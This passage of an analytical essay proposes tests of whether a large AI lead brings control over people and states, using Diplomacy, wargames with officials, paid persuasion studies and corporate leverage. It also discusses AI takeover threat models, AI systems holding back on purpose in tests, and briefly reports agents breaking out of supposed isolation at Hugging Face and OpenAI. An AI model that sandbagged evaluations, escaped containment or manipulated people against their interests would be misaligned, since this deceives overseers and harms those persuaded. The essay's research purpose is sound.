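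*Democratizing Diplomacy* gives an early hint of the curve's shape. It compares twelve models' Diplomacy scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.65, but the models differed less in Diplomacy than on many other tests. For example, o3 was 121 points ahead of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, but their Diplomacy scores were 41.2 and 39.0. The paper suggests that strategic ability may level off in fairly small models.

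This is weak evidence of levelling off. Each score had a margin of about three points, and the opponents were all copies of one small model. The twelve models' ratings also spanned only 135 points, so the top model would be expected to win about 69% of votes against the bottom one.

### Exercises with rules fixed beforehand

When ChatGPT played Russia against NATO attachés, nobody scored whether it achieved its objectives, which were often unclear. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that seemed to serve no larger plan. Wolfe recommends setting a clear objective at the start that the gamemaster can see, and having the AI record each turn which alternatives it rejected and why.

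A stated objective would also let researchers measure success. Before play began, each official could privately list what their country would refuse to give up, and researchers could later count how many of those things the AI obtained. In half the exercises, a team of skilled people would play the AI's part with the same forces and objective.

The umpires would have to decide in advance how likely each kind of action is to work. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's expectations could write one set of rules, and someone who shares Weisiger's another. Each group of officials would play under one set, without knowing which. If a player invented something the rules didn't cover, a panel would judge it without knowing whose idea it was.

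Supporters of the conversion view should expect stronger models to get more than the human teams under either set of rules, including things that officials had sworn to keep. If strong models did no better than people even under Aschenbrenner's rules, that would be strong evidence against the view. Supporters of the resistance view should expect the AI to win small concessions at most. If officials gave up something on their lists under Weisiger's rules, these supporters would have to explain why. If the AI did well only under Aschenbrenner's rules, the exercise would mainly show how much the outcome depends on the rules.

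League and Dawson argue that repeating the exercise many times with one model would not be enough, because more runs would make the result more precise without removing the model's bias. They recommend using several models and comparing their play with people's, with historical cases and with the best possible play in games that mathematicians have solved.

They also want researchers to use the same version of a model throughout a study, since companies often update their models. Researchers could do this by storing a model on their own computers, but that would usually rule out the most capable models, which is a serious drawback when the question is about a very large lead.

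### Persuasion that costs something

AI has out-persuaded champion debaters in single conversations, but the people being persuaded had almost nothing at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of repeated conversations and of higher-stakes choices, such as large or recurring donations.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer study in which 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Nobody argued for the other side. After each conversation, participants said how they would divide a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a charity.

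Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered for the study completed all four conversations. Those who stay may be easier to influence than those who leave, so a test of control should count leaving as refusal.

In a more demanding test, researchers could give each participant £100 to keep and follow them for three months. Each week, one AI system would ask for part of the money for a cause that the participant had opposed at the start, and another would argue for keeping it. Researchers would vary how much the first system asked for and how much more capable it was than the second.

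If the resistance view is right, a better persuader should get a few more pounds but not the whole £100. A much weaker opponent should be able to cancel most of its effect, because "keep your money" is an easy case to make. If the conversion view is right, a persuader with a large enough advantage in skill should get people to give large sums even when an opponent argues against it. The conversion view would be seriously weakened if the best available persuader did no better than a poor one when asking for large sums. The resistance view would be seriously weakened if people regularly gave most of their money to causes they had opposed, even after hearing good reasons not to.

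There is already some evidence that effort matters. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also let people raise money for the group behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. Talking to the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was left out of the analysis. Clicks and signatures are on different scales, so the two effects can be compared only roughly.

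Opposing arguments also seem to help people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people judged unfamiliar scientific claims more accurately after reading a debate between two copies of the same AI model, but not after questioning a single copy that argued for one answer. The experiment did not test a strong persuader against a weak opponent. The opponent also has to be real, since merely framing a conversation as a debate did not detectably weaken the AI's effect in *Just the Facts*.

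### Companies and states that already lead

Some companies and governments are already ahead of others in AI, so researchers don't need an experiment to study whether a lead brings control. They would list the demands that each leader made of its rivals, customers or government, including those that failed. For each demand, they would record whether the target complied and whether it was still complying a year later.

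A test of control is more informative if it looks at whether a target gives in to a demand it had already refused. Sales should not count as evidence, because customers who pay for the best model do so by choice.

On the conversion view, compliance should increase with the size of the lead. Some compliance should also outlast the lead, because the leader would have used its time ahead to secure something durable, such as a favourable law or control of the chip supply. On the resistance view, targets should instead turn to the next-best supplier or wait for others to catch up.

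In July 2026, Hugging Face switched to the downloadable GLM-5.2 when leading commercial models blocked its attack data. The case shows how little leverage a supplier has when a substitute is good enough, although nobody was trying to control Hugging Face.

Such substitutes may be close behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, lagged the best closed ones by about four months.

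Whether a four-month lead is short depends on how fast technology is progressing. Kokotajlo thought a lead worth 30 years of industrial-era progress might be enough to take over. If progress were 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, four months would be worth about 33 years, but at 10 times as fast, only about three. A company may also have unreleased models that are further ahead than its public ones.

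For now, both views predict that a company with a few months' lead in AI will fail to make a government do anything important, so only a success would help show which view is right. Researchers would still have to rule out the company's wealth as the explanation by comparing the company with equally rich companies that have no such lead.

### Forecasts before the results

These tests would be more useful if people on both sides first published how likely they think each result is. They should also say how likely they think the test is to show whether a superintelligent advantage would bring control. Otherwise the side that predicted wrongly can decide afterwards that the test was irrelevant.

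Good questions are those on which the two sides' probabilities differ most. Suppose one side gives an event a probability of *p* and the other gives it *q*. If the first side is right, the answer will on average favour it by this many bits, where one bit doubles the odds:

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

If we take Yudkowsky's probability as 16% and Christiano's as 8%, their bet on the Mathematical Olympiad provided only about 0.05 bits of evidence on average if Yudkowsky was right. The AI system would probably fail, and the failure would hardly change anyone's mind. A question to which they gave probabilities of 60% and 10% would provide about 1.1 bits, more than twenty times as much.

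Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion could become a question of this kind. They and their critics would have to agree on what counts as acting against one's own interest, such as giving £50 to a cause one had opposed. Forecasters could also predict the results of experiments not yet run, and researchers could start with those on which the forecasters disagree most.

### Why these tests can mislead

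Any test run before a superintelligence exists will involve a smaller lead than a superintelligence would have. A win rate that levels off at a lead of 800 points might rise again at 3,000 if the system gained some new ability, such as inventing its own weapons. Tests using the game Diplomacy could not show this, because its rules don't allow new weapons.

An AI system may also perform below its ability in a test because its safety filters block some moves, the researchers give it poor instructions, or it holds back on purpose. These possibilities weaken the evidence from a failure but not from a success.

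Suppose again that the system has a 0.6 probability of winning if the conversion view is right and 0.1 if the resistance view is right. If the system always tried to win, a loss would lower belief in the conversion view from 50% to about 31%. If there were a 30% chance that it would deliberately lose, whichever view was right, a loss would lower belief only to about 38%. A win would still raise belief to about 86%, because a system that was holding back would not have won. Early tests of this kind can therefore provide stronger evidence for the conversion view than against it.

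Some realistic tests would be too dangerous to run. To find out whether an AI system could get real officials to betray their governments, researchers would have to let it try. The break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI began as tests in which the agents were supposed to be isolated.

Even a safe experiment can produce dangerous records. The UK's AI Security Institute does not let Hackenburg and colleagues share most of their transcripts, partly because a developer could train more persuasive models on conversations labelled with how far they changed people's minds. The policy is sensible, but it makes the results harder for others to check.

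### Which results could come in time

A result can affect the race for AI only if it arrives before governments commit to winning the race or to sabotaging whoever is ahead. Forecasters could publish their probabilities within weeks. Twenty Diplomacy games might take a few months to organise and play, and researchers could repeat them with each major new model to see whether the win rate keeps rising.

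Exercises with officials would take longer, because busy people would have to attend many sessions. A three-month persuasion study with a follow-up six months later would take most of a year, and by then the models it tested would probably be out of date. Evidence from companies and states would take the longest, because compliance would have to be tracked for at least a year.
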